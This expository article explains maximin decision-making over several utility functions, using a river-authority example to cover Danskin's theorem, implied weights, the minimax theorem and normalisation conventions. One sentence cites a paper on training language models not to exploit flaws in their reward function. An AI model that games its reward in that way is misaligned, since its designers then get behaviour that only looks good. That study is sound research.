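# Optimising for the worst-served of several utility functions, and what it costs the others

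## What it means to optimise for the worst of several utility functions

In decision theory, a utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When the outcome of a choice depends on chance, an option is usually rated by its expected utility, or expected score, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Someone with a single utility function takes the option with the highest expected score. With several functions, this rule may not identify a single best option, because the same option can score high under one function and low under another.

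One way out is to rate every option by the lowest expected score that any of the functions gives it, and to take the option whose lowest score is highest. Decision theorists call rules of this shape maximin, or maxmin. Write X for the available options, U for the set of utility functions (the family), and E[u(x)] for the expected score of option x under function u. Maximin over the family then solves

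max over x in X of ( min over u in U of E[u(x)] ).

Suppose a public authority controls the water level in a river valley where wet and dry years are equally likely. Function A measures how well the valley's wildlife does, and function B measures the farmers' harvest. The authority can pump water to hold the level steady, which yields 9 under A and 3 under B in any year. Or it can leave the level alone, which yields the same scores in a wet year, but 1 under A and 5 under B in a dry year.

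| Option | Expected score under A | Expected score under B | Lowest | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 9 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Leave alone | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

B is the worst function for both options, meaning the member of the family with the lowest expected score (several can tie). Under maximin, the authority leaves the water alone, because that option's expected score under B is 4, compared with 3 for the other option. This guarantees the authority an expected score of at least 4, whichever of the two functions is the right one.

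The main alternative to maximin is the averaging rule, which picks the option with the highest average score. It can weight each function by how likely it is to be right, or weight them all equally, which amounts to adding up the scores. The rule picks pumping under equal weights, and under any weights that put more than one fifth on A. Maximin doesn't use these weights, which is why critics have long called it too pessimistic.

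### Averaging first or taking the minimum first

Two other calculations look similar to this one. The expectation of the minimum reverses the order of the steps, taking the lower of the two scores in each year and then averaging over the years. The minimum over outcomes leaves out probabilities and uses only the worst possible outcome. People usually apply it with a single utility function, but it can be extended to a family by taking the lowest score that any function gives to any outcome.

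| Calculation | Pump | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of the expected scores | 3 | 4 |
| Expectation of the minimum | 3 | 2 |
| Lowest score under any function in any year | 3 | 1 |

Only the top row favours leaving the water alone. The figures never rise as you read down each column, and this holds in general. In any given year, the lower of the two scores is at most the score under A or B, so its average cannot exceed either expected score. An average also cannot be lower than the smallest number that goes into it.

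The order of the steps matters most when the chooser can randomise. Suppose one plan scores 8 under A and 2 under B, and another scores 2 under A and 8 under B. Each has a lowest expected score of 2. A fair coin toss between them has an expected score of 5 under both functions, so maximin over the family ranks the toss above either plan. The expectation of the minimum stays at 2, because one of the functions gives a score of 2 however the coin lands. Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, defends the toss with a similar case. A pessimist who picks one plan outright already expects it to turn out to be the bad one, so the toss can't leave him worse off than he expected and might leave him better off. This defence works for someone who cares about prospects before the toss, but less well for someone who must answer for the result afterwards.

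### Where a family of utility functions comes from

A chooser may be unsure which goal is right. Cerreia-Vioglio gives the example of an environmental policy whose physical effects are well understood but whose economic value is unclear. The river authority is in that position if its hydrologists can forecast the water but nobody can settle how much wildlife is worth relative to crops. Someone unsure of their own future tastes faces the same problem, and each utility function then represents a taste they might turn out to have.

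Sometimes a single set of preferences exists, but the chooser or an adviser knows only part of it. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) describes a person facing an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. She can say only that the gamble is worth as much to her as a sure sum somewhere between $3,500 and $4,500. Each sum in that range corresponds to a different utility function for money, and her answer doesn't rule any of them out.

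There may also be several utility functions because several people have a claim on one decision. If A describes what the valley's conservationists want and B describes what its farmers want, one water level has to be chosen for both functions, even if nobody is unsure of anything. The formula is the same in all these cases, but the reasons for using it differ.

If one option scores at least as high as another under every utility function, no special rule is needed to compare them. Maximin also ranks that option at least as high, because its lowest score is at least as high as the other's. In the valley, the functions disagree, since pumping scores higher under A and leaving the water alone scores higher under B. Cerreia-Vioglio treats the minimum as a cautious way to complete the ranking when the functions disagree.

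The choice can therefore depend on which functions are in the family, because adding a function can lower an option's lowest score but never raise it. Suppose we add a function C that scores outcomes by how safe a downstream town is from flooding. Under C, pumping has an expected score of 6 and leaving the water alone has an expected score of 1. The lowest scores are now 3 for pumping and 1 for leaving the water alone, so the choice switches to pumping.

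### From the worst state to the worst function

The rule descends from work that the statistician Abraham Wald published between 1939 and 1950. His model has one utility function and a set of possible states of the world, with no probabilities attached, and it ranks decisions by their results in the least favourable state. If the authority had only function A, pumping would rate 9 and leaving the water alone would rate 1, its score in a dry year. Mathematicians often picture the model as a game in which the chooser moves first and an opponent then picks the worst state.

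Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), brought probabilities back in. Their chooser still has a single utility function u but holds a whole set C of probability distributions (a set, unrelated to function C above), and values an option f at

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where E_P is the expectation under distribution P. If the authority believes only that the chance of a wet year lies between 30 and 70 per cent, the expected score of leaving the water alone under A runs from 3.4 to 6.6, and the model values it at 3.4.

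Maximin over a family turns this around, with one set of probabilities and many utility functions. The basic theorem for it comes from Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*. He asked which preferences over lotteries (options with known probabilities) one can write as a minimum over utility functions, so that a person likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q exactly when

min over u in U of E_p[u] ≥ min over u in U of E_q[u].

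Cerreia-Vioglio restates the conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries, and her comparisons are never circular. Her preferences are continuous, so a tiny change in the probabilities does not overturn a strict preference. If she finds two lotteries equally good, she likes any random mixture of them at least as much as either, as with the coin toss above. Some outcome is at least as good as every lottery. Mixing two lotteries with that best outcome in the same proportion does not change how she ranks them.

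The last condition is a weak form of the independence axiom, the central assumption of ordinary expected utility theory. Under the full axiom, mixing two lotteries with any third lottery in the same proportion preserves their order. A person who ranks lotteries by their minimum score can violate this. Suppose lottery p scores 8 under A and 2 under B, and lottery q scores 3 under both. She prefers q, because its minimum is 3 and p's is 2. Mixing each half and half with a lottery that scores 2 under A and 8 under B reverses her preference, because the mixture with p scores 5 under both functions, while the mixture with q scores 2.5 under A and 5.5 under B. Mixing with the best outcome cannot cause a reversal, because all the functions in Maccheroni's representation give that outcome the same number. If that number is 10, the half-and-half mixture with p scores 9 under A and 6 under B, and the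 mixture with q scores 6.5 under both, so she still prefers the mixture with q.

Certainty has the corresponding role in Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. They require the ranking of two options to stay the same when both are mixed with a third, but only if the third is the same in every state. The value of such an option does not depend on the probability distribution over states. Cerreia-Vioglio therefore calls Maccheroni's model the dual of Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

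A theorem of this kind describes behaviour. Maccheroni has in mind a conservative person who is unsure how to value the outcomes and acts as if she were computing many expected utilities and taking the worst. The evidence on whether real people choose this way is indirect. Cerreia-Vioglio points to a review by Camerer and Ho of experiments on betweenness, the assumption that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as either. Almost all of the twenty experiments contradicted betweenness, but most of the violations fit a liking for mixtures in only half of them. These results make the mixing condition plausible for some people and some choices, but they do not test whether people judge a lottery by its worst expected utility.

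Cautious expected utility, a model by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, is closely related to Maccheroni's but takes the minimum of certainty equivalents. For each utility function, the person works out the sure sum of money that would be exactly as good as the lottery, and then values the lottery at the lowest of these sums. The woman with the $10,000 gamble would pay at most $3,500 for it. A sure payment of $3,500 is worth $3,500 under every function, so caution doesn't lower its value, and the model can therefore explain why people are strongly attracted to risk-free options. Maccheroni's model lacks this feature, because even a sure outcome can have different utilities under different functions. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), a paper on comparing preferences, treats cautious expected utility and the Gilboa–Schmeidler model as special cases of one general maxmin preference. Cautious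 expected utility fixes the beliefs and varies the utility function, and the Gilboa–Schmeidler model does the reverse.

### Computing the choice when preferences are only partly known

Maccheroni's theorem starts from a person's complete preferences and shows that a family of utility functions exists. In practice, an adviser has to make a decision with only a few of the person's answers. Armbruster and Delage proposed preference robust optimisation for this situation. The method collects all the utility functions that fit the person's answers so far, called the ambiguity set, and finds the decision with the highest worst-case expected utility over that set.

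Suppose a person can receive $0, $50 or $100, where $0 has utility 0, $100 has utility 1, and only the utility of $50 is unknown. She says she prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100, so the utility of $50 is at least 0.5. She also prefers an 80 per cent chance of $100 to the sure $50, so it is at most 0.8. She must now choose between a sure $50 and a 60 per cent chance of $100. The gamble scores 0.6 under every utility function consistent with her answers, while the lowest score for the sure $50 is 0.5, so the method picks the gamble. If she then says she prefers the sure $50 to a 65 per cent chance of $100, the utility of $50 is at least 0.65 and the method picks the $50.

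With more outcomes the principle is the same, and each answer becomes a linear inequality that the utilities must satisfy. In *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace the approach to Maccheroni and credit Armbruster and Delage with showing that, under mild conditions, the problem reduces to a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. Wu and colleagues extend the method to outcomes with two or more attributes, such as several measures of a patient's quality of life. In that setting, a risk-averse person's utility function need not be concave, as the earlier technique required, so they approximate it with flat pieces. They also assume that the answers are consistent, since contradictory answers would leave no utility functions in the family.

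The method protects the person only if her true utility function is in the family, which is a reason to keep the family large. But *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) says excessive conservatism is a primary concern when the family is large, and presents better questioning as part of the solution. In the example above, the third question raised the guaranteed score from 0.6 to 0.65.

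The utility functions can also be different weightings of the same criteria. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) studies decisions in healthcare operations where large language models supply the weights. These weights vary, and the paper's robust models guard against the worst case over a set of them.

### What the numbers in a utility function carry

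Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the preferences that it represents unchanged. If v = a·u + b with a greater than zero, then E[v(x)] = a·E[u(x)] + b for every option x, so the option with the higher expected score under u also has the higher one under v. (A negative a would turn the ranking upside down.)

Multiplying function A by 10 and adding 3 raises the score for pumping from 9 to 93 and the expected score for leaving the water alone from 5 to 53. Pumping still ranks higher. Attitudes to risk don't change either. A sure outcome that scored 5 was exactly as good as an even chance of 9 or 1, and its new score, 53, is halfway between 93 and 13. The change preserves the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so the zero point and the size of the unit can be chosen freely. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem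 likewise determines the chooser's utility function only up to a change of zero and unit.

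## How taking the minimum sends effort to the lowest function

Suppose the river authority has settled the zero and unit of each function and now has 12 units of effort to spend, say 12 months of a work crew's time. Function A still measures wildlife, B the harvest, and C the downstream town's safety from flooding. If the crew spends a months on wildlife, b on the harvest and c on flood defences, the expected scores are

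A = 12 + 4a, B = 6 + 2b, C = c, where a + b + c is at most 12.

A function's return is how much its expected score rises with one more unit of effort. The returns here are 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so wildlife (A), which starts with the highest score, is also the easiest to improve.

Before any work, A, B and C score 12, 6 and 0. Because C is lowest, the minimum can rise only if the crew works on flood defences. This stays true for six months, until C reaches 6 and matches B. After that, working on only one of them would leave the other at 6, so the crew has to raise both. A month of work adds twice as much to B as to C, so C needs twice as many months. The crew therefore spends two of the last six months on B and four on C.

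The crew ends up spending no time on A, 2 months on B (the harvest) and 10 months on C (flood defences), for scores of 12, 10 and 10. No other plan raises the lowest score above 10. Getting both B and C to 11, for example, would take 2.5 months on the harvest and 11 on flood defences, a total of 13.5 months rather than 12.

The crew would reach the same result without algebra by working each month on whichever function is lowest. After the sixth month, it would spend one month of each further three on the harvest and two on flood defences, however it broke ties.

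Water poured into three connected columns settles in the same way. Columns A, B and C have floors at heights 12, 6 and 0 and widths of 1/4, 1/2 and 1, where each width is the effort it takes to raise that function by one point. Twelve units of water first fill column C to a height of 6, then spread across B and C and settle at 10. Column A stays dry because its floor is at 12.

Raising both B and C to 12 takes 15 months, so wildlife gets nothing until the budget exceeds that. This happens even though a month spent on wildlife would add the most to the total score.

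### Danskin's theorem

The crew's first six months illustrate a general result about minimums. Write m(x) for the lowest expected score of option x, and W(x) for the set of worst functions at x. If the chooser takes a small step from x in some direction d, then

rate of change of m = min over u in W(x) of the rate of change of E[u(x)],

with both rates measured in direction d. Functions above the minimum drop out of the formula, because a small enough step cannot bring any of them down to the lowest score.

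Mathematicians call this Danskin's theorem. *The directional derivative* (Danskin, 1967), a chapter of a book on max-min theory and weapons allocation, studies functions of two variables whose second variable ranges over a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded). *On the Theory of Max-Min* (Propoi, 1977) gives the formula for a minimum. The formula requires each function's slope to vary continuously, both as the option changes and across the family of functions. With only three functions, the second condition holds automatically, and straight-line scores like the crew's meet the first.

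After six months, the scores are (12, 6, 6), with B and C tied for lowest. The table shows how fast each score and the minimum would rise from then on, depending on how the crew spends its time.

| Where the next effort goes | A | B | C | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All to B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All to C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half to B, half to C | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
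| One third to B, two thirds to C | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The last split is the best, because any other split makes B or C rise more slowly, and the minimum rises only as fast as the slower of the two.

The minimum also has a kink at this point. More work on C alone would leave the minimum at 6, but less work on C would lower it by a point per month. An ordinary derivative requires the same slope in both directions, so the minimum has no derivative here, which is why the theorem deals with one direction at a time.

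The theorem also provides a way to check the final answer. At (0, 2, 10), moving effort from C to either of the other functions lowers both C and the minimum at a rate of 1. Moving effort from B lowers the minimum at a rate of 2. No effort can be moved from A, because the crew spent no time on it. So no small move raises the minimum, and when scores are linear in effort, this proves that no large move does either.

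Finding the worst of three functions only requires comparing three numbers, but it can be hard in a larger family. Vorob'ev's Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, *Maximin*, points out that the worst case can jump abruptly as the option changes, even when the scores are well behaved. If the crew worked only on flood defences, the worst function would switch from C to B at six months, though the lowest score would not jump. Propoi notes that most methods search for the worst case again at every step, which generally takes a lot of computation.

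### When the lowest functions end up level

B and C finish on the same score because, if they differed, moving effort from the higher to the lower would raise the minimum. Suppose the crew had spent (0, 3, 9) months, for scores of (12, 12, 9). Moving a little time from the harvest to flood defences would lower B and raise C, which is the minimum. The same argument applies whenever effort spent on a function above the minimum could raise the lowest one, so the functions that receive effort usually tie at the best allocation.

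Propoi gives an example in which the best choice is the point where the worst case changes. One player picks a point between −1 and 1, and an opponent who has seen it picks a second point in the same range. The first player wants the squared distance between the points to be small, and the opponent wants it to be large. The first player's best choice is 0, where the opponent does equally well by picking either end. Moving towards one end would increase the distance to the other.

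The scores do not always end up equal, however. A finishes 2 points above the others because it started at 12, and the crew spent no effort on it that could be moved to the other functions. The authority could close the gap only by damaging wildlife, which would help neither of the other functions.

The lowest function may also reach a ceiling. Suppose the town's flood safety could never score more than 4. Four months of work would bring C to 4, and nothing could raise the lowest score further. Every use of the other eight months would then be equally good under maximin, including leaving the crew idle.

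Work on one function can also raise another. Suppose each month on flood defences also added a point to the harvest, perhaps because the same banks protect the fields. The best plan would then put all 12 months into flood defences, giving scores of (12, 18, 12). B would finish 6 points above C, but the crew could not move effort away from B because they would be spending none on the harvest.

Effort may also come only in large pieces. If the authority has to hire the crew in blocks of four months, its best plan is (0, 4, 8), which scores (12, 14, 8). The lowest score is then 8, instead of the 10 possible without blocks. B is 6 points above C, but moving B's block to C would give (12, 6, 12), making B the lowest at 6.

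### The weights behind the choice

An authority that averaged the scores could have chosen the same plan with the right weights. These weights, w_A, w_B and w_C, are at least zero and add up to 1. A month on the harvest adds 2w_B to the weighted average, and a month on flood defences adds w_C. If one of these amounts were larger, the authority would shift every month spent on the other activity to that one. The plan spends time on both, so 2w_B must equal w_C.

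A's weight is zero because A scores above the minimum. The implied weights are the ones that make the best weighted average equal to the guaranteed score, and any weight on a function above the minimum would push the average above that score. The maximin plan can still be among the best for the averager when A has a small weight. Under weights of (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), for instance, a month adds 4/7 to the average wherever the crew spends it. But the plan's weighted average would then be about 10.3, which is more than the 10 that the authority can guarantee. With A's weight at zero, the other two conditions give (0, 1/3, 2/3).

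Under these weights, the plan's average is 10/3 + 20/3 = 10. More generally, when work on one function leaves the others unchanged and every function that ties has received some effort, the implied weight of each of those functions is

w_i = (1/r_i) / (sum of 1/r_j over the functions that tie),

where r_i is the return of function i. A low return therefore means a high weight. In the tank, these weights are each column's share of the water's surface, and they are also the shares in which the crew would divide one more month.

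The weights also measure how much the guarantee would gain from outside help. If a grant raised the harvest score by 3 points without any extra work from the crew, they could move a month to flood defences, and both scores would reach 11. The guarantee would rise by 1 point, a third of what the grant added. If the grant added 3 points to flood safety instead, the guarantee would rise by 2, to 12. Adding them to wildlife would not raise it.

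The weights alone do not always determine the maximin plan. An averager with weights of (0, 1/3, 2/3) is indifferent between all ways of dividing the 12 months between B and C. Spending all of them on the harvest gives scores of (12, 30, 0), whose weighted average is also 10, but leaves the town with nothing. If the weight on B were even slightly above one third, the averager would strictly prefer that plan. The indifference arises because returns in the example never diminish. If each extra month on a function added less than the one before, the averager's single best way to divide the time between B and C would be the maximin plan. Some machine-learning procedures rely on this connection and adjust the weights step by step during training.

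### Weights that depend on the options

Someone who averages over functions because they are unsure which is right uses each weight as a degree of confidence. Evidence about the functions can change that confidence, but a change in the crew's budget should not. The weights implied by taking the minimum, however, can change with the budget.

| Months available | Months on A, B, C | Scores | Implied weights |
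|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 0, 5 | 12, 6, 5 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 12 | 0, 2, 10 | 12, 10, 10 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 22 | 1, 5, 16 | 16, 16, 16 | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 |

The authority acts as if only flood safety mattered when it has five months available, but as if all three functions mattered when it has 22, even though it knows nothing more about wildlife.

A change in the returns has a similar effect. More of the budget goes to the worst function when it is harder to raise. If the authority buys a machine that doubles the return on flood defences, so that C = 2c, the best plan for 12 months is (0.6, 4.2, 7.2), and all three functions reach 14.4. C's implied weight falls from 2/3 to 2/5 because flood safety has become easier to improve. If a breakdown had instead halved the original return, the crew would have spent all 12 months on flood defences and raised C only to 6.

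When the return on a function rises, someone maximising the average has reason to spend more time on it, or at least no reason to spend less. Under maximin, the crew spends less time on flood defences after buying the machine, because it takes less work to keep C level with the others. This makes sense if the aim is to bring every function up to some standard. It is harder to defend if the weights are supposed to express how much each function matters.

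### The minimax theorem

The link between maximin and averaging holds well beyond this example. An opponent who chose the weights could bring the average down to the lowest score, by putting all the weight there, but no further. Taking the minimum over the functions is therefore the same as letting an opponent choose the weights after seeing the option. The minimax theorem says that, under certain conditions, the opponent could just as well choose first:

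max over x of ( min over w of Σ w_i E[u_i(x)] ) = min over w of ( max over x of Σ w_i E[u_i(x)] ).

The left-hand side is the maximin score. On the right-hand side, the opponent announces the weights, and the chooser then picks the option with the highest weighted average. The implied weights are the ones that make this average as low as possible.

In the crew's case, an opponent who announced equal weights would do badly, because the averager would put all 12 months into wildlife, for scores of (60, 6, 0) and an average of 22. Putting all the weight on C would lower the best average to 12, and weights of (0, 1/3, 2/3) would lower it to 10. No weights can lower it further, because the crew can guarantee a score of 10.

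One half of the theorem needs no special conditions. As Vorob'ev notes, the maximin value never exceeds the minimax value, because it can only help the chooser to know the weights before choosing. For a finite family, the two are equal if the set of options is convex and each expected score is concave. Convexity means that any blend of two options is also an option. Concavity means that the blend scores at least as much as the same blend of their scores, which rules out increasing returns. The weights already form a closed, bounded and convex set, and the average is linear in them, so nothing further is needed on that side. (If there are infinitely many options, there may be no best one, and the theorem then concerns the value that the options can approach.)

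If the crew is hired in four-month blocks, the first condition fails, because a plan halfway between two others may not be available. The best lowest score is then 8. An opponent who has to announce the weights first still cannot hold the averager below 10, because (0, 0, 12) and (0, 12, 0) are both still possible. The maximin plan (0, 4, 8) still has the highest weighted average under weights of (0, 1/3, 2/3), but that average is 10, which no longer equals the guaranteed score of 8.

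The authority can recover the guarantee it lost by hiring in blocks if it tosses a fair coin between (0, 4, 8) and (0, 0, 12). The expected score is then 10 under B, halfway between 14 and 6, and 10 under C, halfway between 8 and 12.

Randomising makes any set of options convex, which is why the theorem so often applies. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), a paper on training language models not to exploit flaws in their reward function, uses Fan's 1953 version. The options are policies, each of which assigns probabilities to a model's possible responses to a prompt. Mixing two policies gives another policy, so the set is convex. The paper assumes that the class of reward functions is compact and shows that one can then swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. A designer can therefore look for the least favourable reward function first, then for the best policy under it. If only one policy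 is best under that reward function, it is also the maximin policy.

### Tossing a coin between two rejected options

Randomising can also change which options are worth considering. Suppose the authority has only functions A and B and must choose between a wildlife plan that scores (5, 0), a harvest plan that scores (0, 5) and a compromise that scores (2, 2). Their lowest scores are 0, 0 and 2, so maximin picks the compromise. But a fair coin toss between the other two plans beats it, with an expected score of 2.5 under both functions. Any toss that gives the wildlife plan a chance between 40 and 60 per cent also has an expected score above 2 under both functions.

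This ranking breaks the independence axiom, as the one with lotteries p and q did. Someone who follows the axiom and prefers the compromise to each of the other plans must also prefer it to a toss between them. The argument has two steps:

1. She prefers the compromise to the harvest plan. Mixing both with the compromise, half and half, shows that she prefers the compromise to a toss between the compromise and the harvest plan.
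2. She prefers the compromise to the wildlife plan. Mixing both with the harvest plan shows that she prefers a toss between the compromise and the harvest plan to a toss between the wildlife and harvest plans.

Maximin is consistent with the first step but reverses the second. A coin toss between the compromise and the harvest plan scores (1, 3.5), so its minimum is 1. Replacing the compromise with the wildlife plan raises the minimum to 2.5, even though the wildlife plan is worse than the compromise when each stands alone. The wildlife plan's high score under A makes up for the harvest plan's zero, while the compromise scores too low under A to do the same.

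Without the coin, maximin can pick an option that is not best under any weights, as it does with the compromise. If A has weight w, the compromise averages 2, the wildlife plan 5w and the harvest plan 5(1 − w). The compromise would be best only if w were both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6, which is impossible. With the coin, the implied weights are one half each, and the guaranteed score is 2.5.

A liking for mixtures is one of the conditions in Maccheroni's theorem, so anyone who accepts the minimum rule has to accept it too. But whether it is reasonable to prefer the toss depends partly on what happens afterwards. If the coin lands on the wildlife plan, the authority holds a plan whose lowest score is 0, and if it applies maximin again, it will switch to the compromise. It would do the same if the coin landed the other way. An authority that expects to reconsider can therefore count on only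 the compromise's score of 2, and it must bind itself to the result of the toss to get 2.5.

An agent that maximises a fixed weighted average of the utility functions never needs to toss a coin to do as well as possible. For that agent, a toss between two plans is worth the average of the two plans' values, which is never more than the value of the better plan.

### Learning which function is right

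If the compromise scored (3, 3) instead of (2, 2), it would beat the coin toss, because 3 is more than 2.5. Suppose, though, that one of the two functions is right and the authority can commission a study that identifies it 75 per cent of the time, whichever one it is.

The authority can now commit in advance to carrying out the wildlife plan if the study points to A and the harvest plan if it points to B. If A is right, this policy leads to the wildlife plan with probability 0.75 and scores 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 on average. It scores the same if B is right, so the guarantee rises from 3 to 3.75.

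The calculation differs slightly from the one for the coin, because each function is now judged on the assumption that it is the right one. If π is a policy that says what to do after each possible finding, the rule becomes

max over π of ( min over u in U of E[u(x) if the chooser follows π and u is right] ).

A coin toss is equivalent to following a study that is right half the time. Following a study that is right with probability q guarantees 5q, which beats the compromise once q exceeds 60 per cent.

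The authority needs to know how reliable the study is, but not how likely A or B was to be right beforehand. Statisticians sometimes choose an estimator in a similar way, by its average error in the least favourable case. An averager also needs prior probabilities for A and B, and these can outweigh the study. Suppose it starts 90 per cent confident in A. Even if the study points to B, it will still be 75 per cent confident in A, and the wildlife plan will have an expected score of 3.75, against 3 for the compromise. It will therefore choose the wildlife plan whatever the study finds. Under its prior probabilities, that plan has an expected score of 4.5, but it scores 0 if B is right.

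The authority gains from the study, as from the coin, only if it settles its policy before the result arrives and then keeps to it. Suppose the study points to A, and the authority then recalculates each plan's lowest score. The wildlife plan still scores 0 under B and the compromise still scores 3 under both functions, so the authority chooses the compromise. The study makes no difference because the new calculation doesn't use probabilities for A and B.

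This makes it difficult to use evidence that the authority already has. If the study came out last year, the authority could still follow the policy it would have adopted beforehand. But the guarantee of 3.75 is an average over the findings the study might have produced. Once the study has pointed to A, the policy leads to the wildlife plan for certain, which scores 5 if A is right and 0 if B is right.

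## How the choice of zero and unit decides which function counts as worst

So far the river authority has taken the zero and unit of each function as given. Suppose the adviser who built the harvest function subtracts 20 from every score, so that B = −14 + 2b. This doesn't change the farmers' preferences, but the three functions now start at 12, −14 and 0, so B is the lowest instead of C. The crew has to spend seven months on the harvest before B catches up with C, and then divides the other five months so that both rise together. The final allocation of months is about (0, 8.7, 3.3) instead of (0, 2, 10).

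On the original scale, the harvest now scores 23.3 and flood safety 3.3, whereas both scored 10 before. If the adviser had subtracted 100 from the harvest score, the harvest would have scored worst under every possible plan, and the crew would have spent all 12 months on it.

The subtraction doesn't change which plan has the best average, because it lowers every plan's average by the same amount. A change of unit does affect averaging, since multiplying a function by 10 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 10. Both changes affect maximin. If the authority counts flood safety in half points, C = 2c. The same formula applied when the authority bought a machine to double the return on flood defences, so the best plan is again (0.6, 4.2, 7.2), even though there is now no machine and a month's work protects the town no better than before.

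Adding the same constant to all three functions, or multiplying all three by the same positive number, doesn't change the choice. The authority therefore has to settle only two differences between zeros and two ratios between units.

Whoever sets the zeros can make any plan that uses all 12 months win, without changing the units or misreporting anyone's preferences. Subtracting from each function the score it gives the plan makes the plan score (0, 0, 0). Any other plan spends less time on at least one function, which then scores below 0, so maximin picks the original plan. For instance, an adviser who wants to keep the crew on wildlife all year need only subtract 60 from A and 6 from B.

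A similar problem arises in Wald's model, which has one utility function and several states of the world. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider two acts. The first yields 0 in a bad state and 20 in a good one, and the second yields 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second, giving up 10 points in the good state to gain 1 in the bad state. Maximin compares acts by the bad state alone whenever every possible payoff in that state is below every possible payoff in the good one. This might be the case for a firm facing a recession or a boom.

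Puppe and Schlag show that John Milnor's derivation of maximin from a list of axioms fails when the payoffs possible in good states do not overlap with those possible in bad states. A rule that ignores the bad states and ranks acts by their lowest payoff in the good states still satisfies all of Milnor's axioms. One of these axioms requires that the labels on the states make no difference, but it cannot link two states that have no payoff level in common. When the ranges overlap, Milnor's axioms and one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's together lead to maximin. Puppe and Schlag measure all payoffs with a single utility function, so whether the ranges overlap depends only on the problem. With a family of functions, the authority can create or remove an overlap by moving the zero of one function.

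### Three conventions

The authority needs some principle for setting the zeros and units. Write z_i for the original score that becomes function i's new zero, and s_i for the number of original points in its new unit. Maximin then solves

max over x in X of ( min over i of (E[u_i(x)] − z_i) / s_i ).

The table gives the solution for the original scores and for three common conventions.

| Convention | Zeros for A, B, C | Units for A, B, C | Months on A, B, C | Original scores |
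|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 10 | 12, 10, 10 |
| Zero at no effort | 12, 6, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.7, 3.4, 6.9 | 18.9, 12.9, 6.9 |
| From 0 at no effort to 1 at the best achievable | 12, 6, 0 | 48, 24, 12 | 4, 4, 4 | 28, 14, 4 |
| Minimax regret | 60, 30, 12 | 1, 1, 1 | 8, 4, 0 | 44, 14, 0 |

Flood safety gets between zero and ten months, depending on the choice of zero and unit. Keeping the original scores makes sense only if a given score already means the same thing under each function. That could be true if all three functions measured money, or if zero marked a comparable disaster in each, such as the loss of a species, a ruined harvest and a town destroyed by flooding.

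### Setting every function to zero at the status quo

The second row of the table sets the zero of every function at the baseline, in which the crew does no work. The scores become 4a, 2b and c. All three functions start at zero, so the crew has to raise them together to raise the lowest score. One more point on each takes a quarter of a month for A, half a month for B and a month for C, or 1.75 months in all. Twelve months of work therefore raise every function by about 6.9 points.

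This convention counts only changes from the baseline, so wildlife's 12-point head start no longer matters. It suits an authority that wants to be sure its intervention won't make things worse under any of the functions. Doing nothing scores 0 under every function, so the plan maximin picks cannot have an expected score below 0 under any of them.

That guarantee can leave the authority with no reason to act. Suppose one function rises with the water level and another falls by exactly as much. Any plan that raises one score lowers the other, so no plan has a lowest score above 0, and leaving the river alone is among the best choices.

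A shared baseline also keeps maximin from spending most of the budget on a function just because its scores happen to lie far below the rest. The 20 points subtracted from B would have had no effect here, because they would have lowered B's score at the baseline too. But a function that is hard to raise above zero still gets most of the effort. C starts level with the others but gets 6.9 of the 12 months, because a point of flood safety takes four times as much work as a point for wildlife.

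The choice of units also remains open. If flood safety were measured in half points, the best plan from the same baseline would be (2.4, 4.8, 4.8), and C would lose about two months.

The baseline is a forecast of what would happen without the crew, and it may be wrong. If the authority overestimates the harvest without any work by 3 points, it will think B starts 3 points lower relative to B's zero than it does. The authority's plan will then be (1.5, 4.5, 6), which gives the harvest an extra month. For a decision with effects over decades, forecasting the status quo can be as difficult as forecasting the results of the plan.

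### Scaling every function by its range

Range normalisation fixes the unit as well, by scoring each function 0 with no effort and 1 at the best it could reach with the whole budget. Twelve months on wildlife would raise A by 48 points, so each month adds 4/48, or one twelfth, of the range. A month on the harvest or flood defences adds the same fraction, so the crew divides its time equally among the three.

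Adding a constant to a function or multiplying it by a positive number no longer matters, because the scaling cancels both. Each of the three functions is also guaranteed at least a third of its range, since the authority could always give each one a third of the time.

The convention treats going from no effort to the best achievable result as equally important under every function. This may be reasonable when the functions are rival accounts of what is valuable and nobody can say which has more at stake. It works badly when one of them concerns something minor. If the authority added a function for the paintwork on the sluice gates, and the painting needed a year's work, each function would get three months and the town would get a month less work on its flood defences than before.

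People sometimes choose units without meaning to. When a function is a weighted sum of several criteria, multiplying all its weights by the same positive number does not change how it ranks outcomes. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) fixes the size of the weights in two ways, making either the weights or their squares add up to 1. The paper treats the two as equivalent. They are equivalent for a single function, but converting an approximation between them can multiply the error bound by the square root of the number of criteria.

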